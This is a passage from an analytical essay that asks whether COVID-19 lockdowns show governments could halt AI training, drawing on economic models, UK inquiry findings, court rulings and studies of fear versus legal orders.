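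*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and he tries the low figure of 0.01. He sets the risk at 1 percent. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180 years of consumption:

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

That comes to about 1.8 percent of GDP a year.

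The full model gives much larger numbers. In its baseline case, the disaster would come in ten years, half of the 1 percent risk remains however much is spent, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves what is left of the other half. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP over the decade and cuts the total risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. So much spending can be worthwhile for a reduction of a third of a percentage point because the reduction applies to everyone alive.

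If the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, the best share of GDP to spend falls to 8.3 percent. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share is 5.9 percent. Placing a modest value on future generations raises it to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, assuming a risk between 0 and 2 percent and ignoring future generations. The best share averaged 8.1 percent. Spending at least 1 percent was best in 65.1 percent of the runs, but in 33.1 percent it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

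A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), asked how much safety each dollar was supposed to buy. Jones has not measured this. In the simulations, spending a full year's GDP removes anywhere from none to 99 percent of the avoidable risk. The commenter added that people who work on AI safety often accuse one another of making the danger worse. Jones's range excludes that possibility, because at worst the spending in his model has no effect.

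The model assumes that AI development continues, so it isn't directly about a halt. But we can use its value of $10 million per life to estimate how much a halt would have to reduce the risk of death. Suppose a halt cost 3 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or about $25,500 per person. It would be worthwhile if it reduced everyone's risk of death by about a quarter of a percentage point.

That sum leaves out the benefits people would lose by going without the AI. Jones considered them in an earlier paper on how much risk would be worth taking if AI raised growth to 10 percent a year. He found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. Valuing lives in the same way can therefore count against a halt if the delayed AI would have saved many lives.

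### Why voters might refuse

Jones's model can show what spending would be justified if its assumptions are right, but it doesn't represent voters. It assumes one person who pays for safety, receives all the benefit and knows the size of the risk. Real voters disagree about the risk. Under the model, someone who accepts the baseline figure of 1 percent should want to spend 15.8 percent of GDP, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent but otherwise agrees with Jones should want to spend nothing.

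The sums are also hard to imagine as a tax. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $400,000 to a family of four, and few families could pay even a tenth of that each year without giving up something they care about. Regulators use the $10 million figure to justify rules that cost each person very little, so it is weak evidence of how people would vote on a cost large enough to notice.

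The pandemic is a reason not to use this method to predict behaviour. In 2020, Jones and two colleagues used a similar model, with an early mortality rate estimate of 0.44 percent, and found that society would be willing to pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic. The actual loss was about 4 percent. People might have given up more if doing so would have ended the pandemic at once, but they had no such option.

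No one voted to accept the 4 percent loss, either. In his paper, Jones attributes it to individuals who limited their own economic activity. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school based on an interview with him, attributes it to lockdowns and other public health measures. If people mostly stayed at home to protect themselves, their losses are poor evidence that they would accept a law against a danger from AI that they couldn't yet see. Jones also says there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount.

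He told Gilson that the right amount to spend on reducing the risk from AI is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. If voters and governments acted on calculations like his, they would already be spending much more.

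## The view that emergency action comes late and is hard to repeat

Governments accepted enormous economic losses in March 2020, but most had already let weeks pass when cheaper measures could have slowed the virus. Some people who worry about AI see this delay as the pandemic's main lesson. They agree that fear of a catastrophe can outweigh economic cost, but they doubt that it will do so in time or that a government could count on acting that way twice.

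### Krakovna's three tests

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) asked whether gradual progress in AI, known as a "slow takeoff", would leave institutions enough time to deal with its dangers. She used a definition from fellow safety researcher Paul Christiano, under which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, several times faster than today, so even a slow takeoff would be a great upheaval.

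Krakovna thought the pandemic gave institutions the chance to learn from experience, act on warning signs, and agree in good time that they had a serious problem, and that most of them wasted it. A slow AI takeoff seems safer because it would offer the same opportunities, with weaker systems providing the experience.

She uses SARS, an earlier epidemic that spread much less, to show the limits of learning from experience. Health officials drew useful lessons from it, but the new virus was different in ways that mattered, such as being spread by people without symptoms. Safeguards that work on today's AI might similarly fail on a more capable system. In a later comment she added examples from the COVID-19 pandemic. The British government delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because it didn't want to "cancel Christmas", though it was common knowledge by then that early lockdowns work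 much better. Britain and Canada banned travel over the Omicron variant when it was already spreading at home.

Krakovna's most damaging example is the failure to act on warning signs. Western governments had at least a month's notice while the disease spread in China, and experts had predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years. Most governments still didn't stock up on protective equipment or build enough testing capacity. These were cheap precautions against a danger everyone could understand, and she expected governments to do worse with a danger as abstract as advanced AI.

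Consensus also came late. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". Anyone who acted in time had to act before most people agreed, and risked looking hysterical while those who dismissed the danger looked prudent. Krakovna expects the same with AI, partly because people tend to decide that each new advance isn't real AI. There might never be an equivalent of a fire alarm, an event after which everyone knows it is acceptable to react.

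The one sign of improvement she found was that governments generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus. Institutions may therefore get better with practice, at least at recognizing warnings like those they have already seen. She also complained that nobody had restricted experiments that make viruses more dangerous, despite the possibility that this one had escaped from a laboratory. President Trump suspended federal funding for the riskiest of these experiments in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began.

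Her examples count against the view that economic size decides what governments can do. Masks and tests would have cost almost nothing compared with a lockdown. Many governments that neglected them in February gave up a large part of their countries' output in March, so disbelief probably held them back in February more than expense did. Disbelief could also delay a halt to AI, even if the industry were tiny.

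### Would AI allow more time?

The main reply in the comments was that COVID-19 had posed many new problems at once. Countries that would normally have bought masks abroad found that everyone else needed them too, and American officials had almost no recent experience in deciding what a stay-at-home order should cover. The commenter expected AI to be easier because more powerful systems would go wrong for much the same reasons as weaker ones, though with worse effects. Researchers could therefore study those reasons in weaker systems first.

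Another commenter answered that many of the failures of 2020 involved simple, familiar problems. The first commenter conceded this but still argued that a developer can decide not to deploy a dangerous AI system, whereas nobody can completely prevent new diseases from appearing. They also argued that a slow takeoff should allow several years to act, while most institutions took about two months in 2020, from mid-January to mid-March.

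It is less clear that several years would help. The same commenter admitted that AI would probably not produce a distinct crisis that speeds up decisions. Governments had years to prepare for a pandemic and mostly didn't, then did a great deal in two weeks once hospitals were filling up. Krakovna made a similar distinction in her answers, where she said she thought the response during 2020 resembled a takeoff lasting months and the poor preparation before 2020 resembled a slow takeoff. If so, gradual AI progress is better compared to the years before 2020, when governments performed worst.

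The commenter was still fairly optimistic about a halt, believing that people could coordinate not to build advanced AI if making it safe turned out to be impossible. For that reason alone, the commenter put the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80 percent and probably below 50. Another participant was more pessimistic and expected the danger to become a partisan issue, with some people defending dangerous systems and blocking any effective response. Krakovna said the pandemic had changed her view of AI risk only slightly, because she hadn't thought very highly of institutions before it.

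### What British inquiries found about the delay

Krakovna wrote early in the pandemic, and official inquiries have since examined the delay in much more detail. Even senior figures told a British parliamentary inquiry, which reported in October 2021, that they had been reluctant to challenge scientific consensus (Medical Xpress, 2021). Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said he had found it difficult as early as 28 January 2020 to press for widespread testing of people without symptoms. Here a consensus did exist, and it hindered a precaution that would have helped.

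The much larger public inquiry under Baroness Hallett published its report on political decision-making in November 2025. It heard 166 witnesses in person, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*. In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett summed up the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late". By her account, they knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus, and that they couldn't test and trace enough people to contain it, but they still failed to act with urgency. She called February 2020 "a lost month".

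The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated. On 16 March the government advised people to avoid social contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. Hallett thinks the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary, if the advice had come sooner. She says the governments had no choice by late March, but only because of what they had failed to do earlier.

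None of the four had planned for a lockdown or for how to end one. According to the inquiry's first report, quoted in UnHerd (2024), British GDP fell by 25 percent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown, and official assessments of pandemic risk had left this out. The British government therefore accepted a record economic loss that it had not studied beforehand. This supports the view that an emergency can override cost, but it also suggests that the resulting policy may be badly designed.

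The second wave is stronger evidence for the pessimists, because by then the governments had experience, better data, more tests and ample warning. The inquiry found that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in England in late September or early October could have shortened the next national lockdown, or possibly prevented it. The government waited until 5 November. It took a month or more to go from clear evidence of the danger to a legal order, compared with ten days in March. The Welsh government received advice to tighten its rules on 5 October and acted on 23 October. All four governments then kept planning to relax the rules for Christmas while the Alpha variant spread, and reimposed lockdowns soon afterwards.

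There were exceptions. The Scottish government responded quickly to local outbreaks that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown until the Alpha wave. All four governments did learn, though it took about a year and three lockdowns in England. In 2021 they delayed reopening when the Delta variant appeared, to give the vaccination programme time.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The inquiry's best-known finding is that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England during the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The percentage came from a model by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. The two figures imply about 48,000 actual deaths (23,000 ÷ 0.48).

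Britain's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the inquiry's executive summary overstated the certainty of the 23,000 figure by saying that modelling had "established" it. The regulator also checked with Ferguson what the model had simulated. The model had moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the legal order of 23 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 can't be the effect of an earlier order alone. The inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), accepted that "established" was too definitive in his reply of 19 February 2026, also titled *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. He kept the broader finding that the lockdown came a week too late, which the regulator had not disputed, and said it rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

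Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the British and Scottish governments, takes a similar view in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*. He considers the inquiry's finding on timing justified, because most witnesses thought the lockdown should have come a week earlier and Hancock said three weeks, but he calls the number of deaths "more contentious". He had pressed for urgent action from mid-January 2020 and wishes the inquiry had spent more time on alternatives to lockdown, because early action can be less drastic.

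The economist David Paton rejects the estimate. Writing in UnHerd (2025), he cites a review that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 percent on average, and he does not believe a single week could have made a difference of 48 percent. The two figures measure different things, since the 48 percent includes the voluntary measures, but the gap is too wide for this to explain much of it. He also cites evidence that infections in England were falling before each of the three national lockdowns began.

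If Paton is right, the delay caused far fewer deaths than the inquiry concluded. That matters a great deal for whether the lockdowns were justified, but less for the comparison with AI, because ministers were still slow to do what they came to think necessary, whether or not it worked. Delay could be worse with AI, because a halt might protect nobody once someone has trained an uncontrollable system, whereas a late lockdown can still protect everyone who hasn't yet caught the virus.

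### Support for later lockdowns

Most people in Britain supported repeated lockdowns during the first year of the pandemic. In YouGov's polls, 93 percent supported the first lockdown when the government announced it in March 2020, 72 percent supported the second in November, and 85 percent supported the third in January 2021. Growing tired of restrictions does not by itself explain these figures, since support rose between the second and third lockdowns. It probably rose because the Alpha variant was filling hospitals and vaccines offered a way out.

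These polls recorded what people said at the height of each wave. Opinions formed later are more divided and may be a better guide to the next emergency. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in October 2024 about the restrictions in their own area, 44 percent said they had been about right, 38 percent wanted fewer and 18 percent wanted more. A minority as large as the 38 percent can make a policy very hard to repeat if it is concentrated in a party that holds power in many states.

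### Courts and legislatures

Judges upheld many emergency orders, especially in the first months of the pandemic. But several important rulings went against governments:

| Date | Court | Ruling | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2020 | Wisconsin Supreme Court | Struck down the state's stay-at-home order | 4–3 |
| 2 October 2020 | Michigan Supreme Court | Struck down a 1945 law behind the governor's orders | 4–3 |
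| 25 November 2020 | U.S. Supreme Court | Blocked New York's attendance limits at religious services | 5–4 |
| 14 July 2021 | Spanish Constitutional Court | Held that the 2020 home confinement required a stronger emergency declaration | 6–5 |
| 26 August 2021 | U.S. Supreme Court | Ended the federal ban on evictions | 6–3 |
| 13 January 2022 | U.S. Supreme Court | Blocked a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers | 6–3 |

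Four of the six were decided by a single vote. In May 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 not to block California's limits on religious services. It reached the opposite result in the New York case, also by 5–4, after Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The Spanish ruling came more than a year after the confinement had ended, but it allowed fines for breaking the rules to be annulled, and the authorities then began to refund them.

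By September 2021, at least 26 American states had passed laws that permanently weakened public-health powers, according to Kaiser Health News. Kentucky's legislature limited many of the governor's emergency orders to 30 days unless it agreed to extend them. In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution to end emergency declarations after 21 days unless the legislature approves an extension. In Britain, Hallett's inquiry has recommended time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to parliament on their use.

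Most of these laws would not affect a halt to AI, which in the United States would probably come from the federal government, but the last two Supreme Court rulings might. In both cases a federal agency had relied on an old and general law, and the court said that Congress must clearly authorize an agency to make decisions of vast economic and political importance. An agency that tried to stop AI training under a law written for something else could lose for the same reason. The industry's size matters here because the more of the economy an order affects, the more explicit the law behind it has to be. But Congress could satisfy the court by passing an explicit law, however large the AI industry had become.

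### Whether one pause would make another easier

In 2026 Katja Grace, whose earlier essay on slowing down AI disputed that economic incentives are all-powerful, argued briefly for pausing as soon as possible. She was answering people who want to pause later. Some of them think the world has limited "pausing credit", enough for perhaps a few months, and shouldn't waste it on systems that aren't yet dangerous. Some also fear that the public would turn against AI safety if nothing terrible seemed imminent during a pause.

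Grace thinks pausing now is at least as likely to make a later pause easier as harder. Many people withhold support because they assume a pause can't happen, and a successful one would prove them wrong. It would also leave in place the means to pause again. She thinks it would be foolish to attempt the most important action in the world for the first time when everything depends on it. A pause would also take time to arrange, and AI systems would keep improving in the meantime, so no one could stop development at a precise moment.

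One commenter raised COVID-19 as a counterexample. Governments had closed their economies once, but given the politics that followed, the commenter wasn't sure the world was as well prepared for a pandemic as it had been in 2020. Doing something once makes it easier to repeat only if people think it worked, was fair and was worth it. Opponents of pandemic measures had also had years to organize.

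Someone replied that lockdowns became unpopular because they disrupted ordinary life, and that a pause in AI research would barely disrupt it and so needn't provoke the same backlash. The same person also doubted that people were worse prepared for a pandemic, because they remember how to live under restrictions and would take a disease more seriously if it were, say, more dangerous to children. Another participant added that the American programme to develop and distribute vaccines had left a model for the next emergency.

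The original commenter partly agreed, saying that scientific knowledge had improved and public attitudes had probably worsened. The commenter was much less sure that any of this applied to AI.

The British record partly supports both views. After the first lockdown, the government imposed two more within a year, with most of the public behind it. But it delayed longer the second time, because ministers knew the damage a lockdown did and badly wanted to avoid another.

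The point about daily life is a good answer to one kind of backlash, since people who never had to close a shop or teach their children at home would have less to resent. But the opposition to a halt would come mainly from AI companies and their investors, who already have money and lobbyists and wouldn't need years to organize. A halt might also be harder to defend afterwards. If it succeeded, lower share prices might be its only visible effect, whereas during the lockdowns people could see that the virus was still killing others.

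One of the other commenters thought that a pause imposed while the immediate risk was low could backfire, especially if only one country paused and China caught up, and put the chance that an early pause would help a later one at about 50 percent. Another feared instead that a pause would never end, citing nuclear power, where in their view regulators have every reason to prevent accidents and no reason to let anyone build. If that comparison is fair, a halt would be easy to sustain once a government had created an agency to enforce it, but fear of a permanent ban would give the industry another reason to fight the first halt.

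Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, agrees with Grace. He expects an immediate pause to be hard because countries would have to agree on it and work out how to carry it out, but he thinks a pause would be even harder if they waited until AI matched human abilities. People who prefer to wait hope that human-level AI would help with safety research during the pause. To get that help, they would have to recognize the right moment and act almost at once, and few governments managed to do either in 2020.

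## Whether governments or frightened people closed the economy

A restaurant that lost most of its customers in March 2020 might have lost them because the governor ordered it to close, or because they were afraid to come in. If everyone had practised voluntary distancing, avoiding shops, travel and work out of fear, the economy could have shrunk badly without any legal order. If fear emptied the restaurants, the 9 percent fall in American output that spring is strong evidence of how people react to a disease, but much weaker evidence of what a government can impose.

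Rising infections frightened customers and prompted lockdown orders at about the same time, so economists can't separate the effects of fear and the orders just by checking whether business fell when the orders came. They need to compare places where the danger was similar but the law was different.

### Both sides of a state border

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, found such places along American state and county borders. They used location data from nearly 45 million mobile phones to count customer visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries between 1 March and 16 May 2020. By mid-April, visits had fallen about 60 percent.

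Stay-at-home orders seem to explain only a small part of this decline. In a simple comparison, visits to a business were about 51 percent lower when its county had an order. The gap shrank to about 42 percent once Goolsbee and Syverson took local COVID-19 deaths into account. When they then compared only businesses in the same commuting zone (an area within which people travel to work) in the same week, it shrank to about 7 percent.

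In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island, Illinois, had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just across the border in Iowa, never did. People in all four towns followed much the same news and faced much the same outbreak, so fear should have kept similar numbers at home on each side. Any remaining difference in visits is the effect of the order. Across the country, orders explained about 7 points of the 60-point fall in visits.

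Visits fell by only 8 percent when governments imposed orders and rose by only 5 percent when they lifted them. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Research Update Drivers of Economic Decline* added two later periods and again found a modest effect.

Goolsbee and Syverson also found direct signs of fear. Visits dropped steeply before most orders took effect, and dropped further where more people had died. Customers particularly avoided crowds. The busiest fifth of businesses in each industry lost over 70 percent of their visits, compared with about 45 percent for the quietest fifth.

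The orders affected where people went much more than the total number of visits. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30 percent and raised visits to grocers and other food shops by 27 percent. The total hardly changed because the visits one business lost often went to another. The fall in restaurant visits is more relevant than the total to whether a government can shut a particular industry.

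### What the border comparison misses

Foot traffic is a reasonable measure of trade at a hairdresser's but doesn't measure output at a car factory, so Goolsbee and Syverson left out manufacturing. They also couldn't see how much each customer spent.

A more serious problem is that an order on one side of a border may change behaviour on the other. People in Iowa might hear about the Illinois order and stay at home too, or an Iowa café might lose customers who live in Illinois. Researchers comparing the two sides would then attribute part of the order's effect to fear. Elenev, Quintero and colleagues (2021) tested for this by using counties one step further away as a baseline for both the counties with orders and their immediate neighbours. Movement in the neighbouring counties fell a third to a half as much as in the counties with orders.

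If the same was true of visits to businesses, the 7 points are too low:

7 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 10.5

7 ÷ (1 − 1/2) = 14

Orders would then explain between 10.5 and 14 of the 60 points, or 18 to 23 percent of the fall. Goolsbee and Syverson regard their estimate as an upper limit, because customers who cross a border to shop would make an order's effect look larger than it was. They found no sign that customers were travelling further, but that test can't detect people who stay at home because of an order across the border.

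### Denmark and Sweden

Comparisons of whole countries are less prone to this problem, though not free of it. Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020) compared Denmark, which locked down in March 2020, with Sweden, which mostly relied on advice. Consumer spending fell by around 25 percent in Sweden and by 4 percentage points more in Denmark, give or take about one point. The restrictions therefore caused about a seventh of Denmark's fall.

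*Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending* (Andersen, Hansen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, uses data on about 860,000 customers of one bank until 5 April. Denmark closed schools and much of the public sector, and a week later it shut shopping malls, nightclubs and hairdressers and limited restaurants to takeaway. Swedish businesses could generally stay open. The outbreaks in the two countries had looked much the same until then. Cases took off in the same week, and people in both countries began searching Google for "cough" and "fever" unusually often at the same time in mid-February. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the policies may have differed because Sweden's constitution doesn't let the government declare a state of emergency in peacetime.

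The small average difference hides large differences by age. In ProMarket's *Social Distancing Laws Cause Only Small Losses of Economic Activity* (2020), the same economists report that young Danes cut their spending by around 10 points more than young Swedes, while elderly Danes cut theirs by 5 points less than elderly Swedes. They attribute this to the law keeping young people at home, which made it safer for older people to shop. The 4-point average difference is therefore net of the extra spending by older people whose fear the restrictions eased.

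Sweden is an imperfect example of an economy without restrictions, because it banned meetings of more than 500 people on 11 March and of more than 50 on 27 March, and limited bars and restaurants to table service. The comparison also covers less than four weeks and only consumer spending.

### Studies that find a larger effect

In the International Monetary Fund's October 2020 chapter on lockdowns, Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues concluded that lockdown orders and voluntary distancing played a "near comparable role" in the recession. Using Google's data on people's movements in 128 countries, they found that a full lockdown reduced movement by about 25 percent within a week, and each doubling of daily infections reduced it by about 2 percent. At that rate, a rise from one case a day to a thousand, which takes about ten doublings, would reduce movement by roughly 20 percent.

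Fear contributed more to the downturn in rich countries than in poor ones, where fewer people could work from home or live on savings for a while. Caselli and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated fear's effect, because they measured it only by people's response to rising case numbers. Their measure would miss someone who stayed at home after hearing that a celebrity was ill.

They also looked at job advertisements, which cover some of the activity that foot-traffic data miss. Advertisements for jobs in hospitality and personal care fell before stay-at-home orders, presumably because customers were already staying away. Advertisements for manufacturing jobs, where few workers meet customers, fell closer to the date of the orders.

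In *The cost of the COVID-19 crisis*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber attribute more of the American losses to lockdown orders than Goolsbee and Syverson do. They surveyed American households in January and April 2020. The share of people with a job fell by 5.0 percentage points between the surveys, and being under lockdown reduced a person's chance of having a job by 2.8 points. Lockdowns would account for 56 percent of the fall if everyone had been under one, but not everyone was, so the true share must be somewhat lower.

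Coibion and colleagues treated the timing of each county's first confirmed case as a matter of luck and compared counties that had a case by 15 March with those that didn't. Officials often locked down after only a few cases, and about three-quarters of counties had fewer than ten at the time. A first case therefore made an early lockdown much more likely, but it was unlikely to frighten many people by itself. The researchers checked that first cases had little direct effect using Google's data, in which visits to shops and restaurants fell about ten times as much after a lockdown as after a first case. But the first cases may have reached well-connected cities sooner, and a collapse in travel may have hurt those cities more even without an order.

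Their result for spending is harder to believe. Households under lockdown spent about 27 percent less than others. That difference is as large as the entire average fall in the survey, which leaves almost none of the fall to attribute to fear. The question also covered the previous three months, and lockdowns had been in force for at most about five weeks of that time. If the entire difference arose in those weeks, spending under lockdown would have had to fall by about 70 percent relative to other places. People may have answered for the most recent month only.

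The employment result has independent support. Guaitoli and Tochev (2021) attribute about 50 to 60 percent of the changes in American employment and unemployment to lockdowns, including those in neighbouring counties.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. A restaurant may lose nearly all its customers because they are afraid of infection, but keep its waiters on until an order forces it to close. Orders can therefore explain little of the fall in visits but much of the fall in employment.

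The estimates also depend on which orders researchers study. Caselli and colleagues point out that most governments restricted travel and closed schools and workplaces before telling people to stay at home. By then there was less activity to stop, so a stay-at-home order appears to have little effect even if the restrictions as a whole had a large one. This probably lowers Goolsbee and Syverson's main estimate, which covers only stay-at-home orders.

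Results also depend on the statistical method, even with the same data. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19: Lockdowns, Fatality Rates and GDP Growth*, studied 42 countries over the first three quarters of 2020. With some methods, they found that the death rate was an important influence on growth, while with others the strictness of the lockdown was the main influence.

The table applies each estimate to the 9.0 percent fall in American GDP. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates measure visits, spending or jobs rather than GDP, and two of them include other countries.

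| Study | What fell | Share due to orders | Same share of the 9.0% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee and Syverson | Visits to American businesses | 12% | 1.1% of GDP |
| Sheridan and colleagues | Consumer spending in Denmark | 14% | 1.2% |
| Caselli and colleagues | Movement in 128 countries | About half | 4.5% |
| Guaitoli and Tochev | American employment | 50–60% | 4.5–5.4% |
| Coibion and colleagues | American employment | 56% | 5.0% |

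If lockdown orders caused 27 percent of the fall, they cost the economy as much as losing all the investment that the four largest technology companies plan for 2026. The two lowest estimates of the orders' share are below 27 percent, and the others are well above it. If half of that investment goes on imports, losing it would reduce GDP by only 1.2 percent, and even the lowest estimates put the loss from orders close to that.

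A reasonable guess for the United States is that government orders caused between a fifth and a half of the fall, or 1.8 to 4.5 percent of GDP for a quarter. If so, governments probably did impose a loss comparable to the initial loss from a halt, but this is much less certain than if orders had caused the full 9 percent fall.

Governments issued their orders before anyone had made these estimates, so the cost they thought they were accepting is what matters for political feasibility. Andersen and colleagues note that people often described the decision as a simple choice between saving lives and saving the economy. A minister who believed that and still closed the restaurants was willing to accept a larger loss than the order caused. But a minister who could see that the restaurants were already empty may have thought closing them would cost very little.

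### A halt without frightened customers

Fear would do far less to help a government halt AI. People who stayed out of crowded bars in March 2020 were less likely to catch the virus, but someone who cancels an AI subscription because they think a future system could kill everyone gives up something useful and is still almost exactly as likely to be killed by it.

Syverson argues in an article from Chicago Booth, where he teaches, that people take precautions against the virus only until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves. They therefore do too little to protect others, which he thinks justifies legal restrictions. When a danger falls on everyone at once, nearly all the benefit of one person's caution goes to other people. Customers might still abandon a product that leaked their medical records, but that would hurt one company without stopping anyone from training a more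 capable model.

A halt would therefore depend almost entirely on the law. In 2020, many businesses had already lost most of their customers when governments ordered them to close, so they had less to gain by fighting the orders. AI companies would probably be growing quickly until the day of the order, and would have strong reasons to fight it. Most customers stayed away from American businesses for a while after lockdowns ended, but if a court struck down a halt, AI companies could start training again the same day.

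The best precedents for a halt are therefore the cases in which people obeyed without much fear for themselves. They are much better evidence that a halt is feasible than the empty restaurants are, because the law changed what people did when fear gave them little reason to change. Young Danes faced little danger from the virus, but the restrictions still made their spending fall by around 10 percentage points more than that of young Swedes. In 15 large economies that imposed national lockdowns because of severe local outbreaks, Caselli and colleagues found that movement fell strongly even in regions with relatively few cases. The fall in manufacturing job advertisements also suggests that the law changed behavior, although factories may have stopped hiring partly because they expected fewer orders.

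### How many would have to comply

A ban on AI training would need far fewer people to obey it than lockdowns did. Lockdowns required millions of households and businesses to change their daily routines, and no police force could have watched them all. Goolsbee and Syverson's sample alone has 2.25 million business locations. The American Edge Project counted nearly 2,800 new and planned data centres, about one for every 800 of those locations. Probably only a small fraction of data centres, old or new, could train a frontier model, and a few companies control most of that capacity.

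These companies are also easier to inspect than a household, because a large data centre can't move overnight and uses enough electricity for the local power company to notice. Finding training that a rival state has hidden abroad is much harder. At home, a government could put inspectors in every large data centre for less than it would cost to police a single city's bars. Voluntary caution, which accounted for so much of the 2020 shutdown, is less necessary when there are so few people to watch.

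But the number depends on where the government sets the limit. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A thousand such chips would reach the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 10^24 operations, in about a month. Ten chips would reach its lower limit for monitored training, 10^22, in the same time. A government enforcing the lower limit would have to deal with university laboratories and small firms as well as the largest companies, and more people could exceed either limit as chips improved.

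## Who was exempted, who was compensated and how long it lasted

Most lockdown orders exempted a long list of essential businesses and closed the rest. Governments also paid many of the people affected and told them the closures would be short. If an industry can be closed only with exemptions, compensation and an expectation that the closure will be short, 2020 is a good precedent for halting AI only if a halt could include them too.

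### The essential list

Each American state decided what was essential, but many started from a federal list. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect systems such as power grids and telephone networks, published a first version on 19 March 2020 and a more detailed one on 28 March, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Assessment of CISA "Memorandum on identification of essential critical infrastructure workers"* (2020). A later version, CISA's *Advisory Memorandum on Identification of Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers During COVID-19 Response* (2020), stresses that the list was only advice and that states could add to it or remove items from it.

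CISA meant its list of essential workers to be "overly inclusive". It covers staff at hospitals, farms, banks and power stations, but also at shooting ranges, zoos, estate agents, pet food makers, and restaurants that cook for takeaway or delivery.

Computing was well protected. The list names data-centre operators, semiconductor manufacturers and the people who supply cloud computing and remote-working systems, because, CISA said, most of the economy relies on technology. The lockdowns relied on it too, since office workers could stay at home only if their networks kept running. Business Recorder cites a study by Dingel and Neiman, two Chicago economists, which found that people could plausibly do up to 37 percent of American jobs from home, and that these jobs paid 46 percent of wages. Closing the data centres would have sent those people back to the office or out of work.

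### How much of the economy stayed open

Estimates of how many jobs were essential vary widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *107.5 million private sector workers in pandemic-essential industries in 2019* (2021) uses a list from the federal public-health agency and puts the share at 85.0 percent of private-sector jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Essential workers by industry, 2019* counts 55.2 million essential workers, or about 37 percent of American jobs, including 3.2 million workers in communications and IT.

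Businesses in essential industries could still face closures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing the experiences of essential and nonessential businesses during COVID-19* (2021) reports that 16.5 percent of essential businesses surveyed in the summer of 2020 had experienced a government-mandated closure, compared with 31.5 percent of nonessential businesses.

Wages are a better guide to share of GDP than these lists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2020) examined six groups of businesses that the economist Joseph Vavra considered most exposed to the shutdowns, including restaurants, travel, entertainment, personal services, and some shops and factories. They employed 20.4 percent of workers but paid only 12.2 percent of wages. If their share of output was close to their share of wages, they produced about 12 percent of GDP and the rest of the economy about 88 percent. Vavra acknowledged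 that his choice of sectors was subjective, and few states closed all of them completely.

Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2020) made a higher estimate in *Supply and demand shocks in the COVID-19 pandemic*, predicting in April 2020 that closures and lost customers would threaten about 22 percent of American GDP. For each industry, they estimated how much labour would be lost because the industry was nonessential and its staff couldn't work from home, and how far customers would cut back. They then used the larger of the two losses. If closing a theatre company's offices would stop 30 percent of its work but 90 percent of its audience would stay away, its output falls by 90 percent. The 22 percent therefore includes losses at airlines that were allowed to keep flying but lost most of their passengers. It is much larger than the 9 percent fall for the whole quarter because it describes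 the loss only while the restrictions lasted.

The sectors that lockdowns hit directly seem to have made up between 12 and 22 percent of GDP. Even the lower figure is about five times the 2.4 percent of GDP that the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026, so size alone did not protect an industry from lockdowns.

But governments chose to close places where people gathered and which everyone else could do without for a few weeks. They left open finance, energy, computing and, according to the Philadelphia Fed, most manufacturing industries in most states. No government tried to close a large industry that the others depended on, because none had a reason to. The lockdowns are therefore evidence that governments can halt some large sectors, but not that they can halt any large sector they choose.

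The closed sectors also paid poorly. Nearly 54 percent of their jobs were in the lowest-paid fifth of American jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that 38 percent of jobs in the bottom quarter of the wage distribution were vulnerable, against 6 percent in the top quarter. The officials who wrote the orders, and most of their advisers, could work from home. The investors who would lose most from a halt to AI are much better placed to object than workers in the closed sectors were.

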